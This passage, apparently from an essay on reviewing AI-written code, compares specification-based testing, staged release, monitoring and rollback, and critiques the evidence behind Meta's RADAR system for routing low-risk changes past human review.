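A reviewer has to work out what the code will do, whereas a test runs it. A tester working from the rule that orders of "50 dollars or more" get free delivery would naturally try orders of 49.99, 50 and 50.01 dollars. The 50-dollar order would expose the delivery defect even if the tester never looked at the code. Basili and Selby's functional testers also worked from the specification, and they found more of the faults that send a program down the wrong path than code readers did.

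When the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may build the same mistake into both, as in the mocked coupon test. Having a different model write the tests may not solve this. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes research by Richter and Papadakis in which models arrived at the same wrong reading of an unclear task. The researchers identified 12 such tasks by hand in one set of programming problems. It is safer for a person who has not seen the code to decide the right answers, for instance that a 50-dollar order has no fee. An agent can then write the tests around those answers.

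When tests miss a defect, they have usually left out the case that would reveal it. In Shen's benchmark, stricter tests helped to expose faults in up to 55 of the 90 changes that had passed the original tests, which shows that results can depend heavily on who chooses the tests.

### Staged release

After a change passes its tests and review, a company can release it to a small share of customers first. This can expose defects that appear only with real data, devices or traffic. In Paina's study, 10.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed appeared only in a specific environment, and 3.8% needed someone to look at the output. Among the bugs that coding agents found, the figures were 4.7% and 0.7%. The agents mainly inspected code, and a person who only reads a change has the same disadvantage in finding these bugs.

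Suppose the shop handles 100,000 orders a day, and customers enter an expired or mistyped coupon in 3% of them. Releasing the coupon change to everyone at once would crash 3,000 checkouts on the first day, while starting with 1% of customers would crash about 30.

A small first stage can easily miss rare defects. If a defect affects one order in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 orders in the first day's trial will trigger it. A larger or longer trial is more likely to expose the defect, but it would affect more customers.

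### Monitoring and rollback

Those 30 crashes help only if somebody notices them by watching the running program (monitoring) and can restore a version that worked (rollback). Together, monitoring and rollback can limit the harm from problems nobody predicted, including those no reviewer could have seen in a change, such as Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki.

They work best for sudden, obvious failures. The delivery defect would probably escape notice, because a five-dollar fee looks normal. To catch it, the shop would need an alert for any order of 50 dollars or more with a delivery fee, and whoever wrote that alert would have to know the rule. Rollback restores only the code, so it doesn't refund customers, recover deleted records or unsend emails.

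Many defects take years to find. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers will fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the bugs present at the start of 2025 within five years. Maintainers had fixed 2,457, less than half of that number, in the first 18 months. A week without reported problems after release is therefore weak evidence that a change has no defects.

### How Meta routes changes by risk

Most companies can't have a person read every change closely. Meta estimates each change's risk to decide whether it needs a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's RADAR system does this.

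At Meta, the number of significant lines of code per change that people merged rose by 105.9% over one year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases roughly tripled the amount of code per developer. Meta attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

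| Stage | What RADAR does |
|---|---|
| Source | Separates changes by people from changes by automated tools |
| Eligibility rules | Sends certain changes to a person, including those to open-source code and to code covered by a US financial-reporting law |
| Risk score | Uses a machine-learning model to predict which changes could cause a production incident, and keeps only those below a set risk level |
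| AI review | Has a language model read the change, and rejects it if the model finds any sign of risk or scores its own confidence below 8 out of 10 |
| Validation | Runs automated checks before the merge |

Any stage can send a change to a human reviewer. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people are eligible to skip human review. For changes by AI tools, the limit is usually the safest 20%, or 50% for tasks with a good record. Those tasks use prepared prompts for jobs such as removing unused code. A prompt gets the 50% limit only if its changes have caused no production incidents for 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. Meta also limits how many changes each prompt can merge in a day.

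Some changes skip stages. If a conventional program makes the same kind of fixed edit throughout the code, engineers can approve the program once, and its changes skip the risk score and the AI review. Changes by AI tools merge after a delay, during which a person can reject them. An author whose change qualifies can merge it at once and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter check, nobody has to read it.

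By the time Adams and colleagues reported their results, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. It could review as many as 25,000 in a day. People reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. After Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but the paper doesn't give the earlier rate.

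The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring that time to zero.

### What the low incident rate means

These results don't show that automated review is better than human review, because Meta chose RADAR's changes for their low risk. Suppose low-risk changes cause one incident per 10,000 changes, whoever reviews them, and all other changes cause 50 per 10,000. RADAR's changes would then cause incidents a fiftieth as often as the rest, even if its AI reviewer never caught a defect.

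The risk score could account for much of the difference by itself. Adams and colleagues give an example in which it flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes therefore cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the others, before anyone reviews either group. Meta's eligibility rules then remove more of the risk.

Meta also divided RADAR's reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, not only those it merged. If all the reverts and incidents came from merged changes, dividing by merged changes alone would raise the revert rate from a third of the rate for other changes to about half, and the incident rate from one-fiftieth to about one thirty-first. The rates for other changes may need a similar correction, so the true ratios are unclear.

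Experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is the best evidence in the paper that skipping human review did little harm, but the paper doesn't report how many incidents there were or how the experts decided. Counts of reverts and incidents also miss defects that people fix quietly. A fairer test would add human review to a random half of the eligible changes and compare the defects that escape from each half.

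Adams and colleagues show that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully selected changes this way without an obvious rise in serious failures. A company with weaker tests or less experience of staged release might not get the same result.

### Changes that still need a close reading

A company without Meta's records can still route changes by risk. It can consider how much harm a defect would do and how likely a later safeguard is to stop it in time. Close human reading is most worthwhile for:

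- code that handles money, medical records or personal data, or decides who has access to them
- changes that delete or convert stored data, because rollback may not bring it back
- changes to tests, monitoring or the review rules, because a defect there weakens the other safeguards
- changes to functions that many parts of the program use
- changes for which the agent had to make a decision that the specification left open

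Meta follows some of the same reasoning. It excludes AI prompts with words such as "test" in their names from automatic merging, to prevent automated changes to its testing systems without human oversight. The size of a change is a poor guide to risk, since the delivery defect is a single missing character. By contrast, if review misses a mistake in a button's colour, staged release can expose it and rollback can easily undo it.

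*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite view, that coding agents make human inspection unnecessary. Part of its evidence is that few review comments concern defects, but as explained earlier, this doesn't show how many defects reviewers find. Paina's results give a reason for caution about replacing people, because the best agent found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Failures to handle a type of input that the program should support made up 18% of the maintainers' fixes, but only 7.7% of the agents' findings. The study didn't test whether human reviewers would have found the bugs that maintainers fixed.

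People should also read a random sample of the changes the company considers low-risk, to check whether they really are. If they read 300 and find no serious defects, the true rate is probably below 1%. But if reviewers find only half of the serious defects, the rate could be as high as 2%.

### Whether extra layers make people careless

One objection to these safeguards is that each makes people less careful about the others. A reviewer who knows that tests have passed and that the release will be gradual may approve a change without reading it. This is plausible, and many developers already worry that AI reviewers have this effect.

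Whether an extra safeguard does more harm than good depends on how much it catches. Suppose a reviewer finds 50 of 100 defects, and the company adds tests that catch 40% of whatever he misses. If he stays as careful as before, 30 defects escape instead of 50. The company ends up worse off only if he becomes so careless that he finds fewer than 17. If the tests catch only 20% of what he misses, the company is worse off once he finds fewer than about 38. The risk is therefore greatest with a weak safeguard that people trust, which an AI reviewer could easily be if it misses the same defects as the human reviewer.

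Adding more of the same safeguard may also help little. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an experiment by Porter's team in which two inspectors were significantly more effective than one, but four were hardly better than two. The inspectors may have shared blind spots, or made less effort in a larger group. Giving each layer a different job should help with both problems. For example, the reviewer could be responsible for checking that the code does what the shop promised, while the type checker looks for a missing `None`.

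A company can test whether seeing the AI reviewer's verdict makes people less careful by planting defects in code changes and hiding the verdict for a random half of the changes. If people find 40% of the defects when the verdict is hidden and 25% when they can see it, the company should show the verdict only after they have finished reading. It would need about 150 planted defects in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large, so a small team would have to pool its results over a long period.
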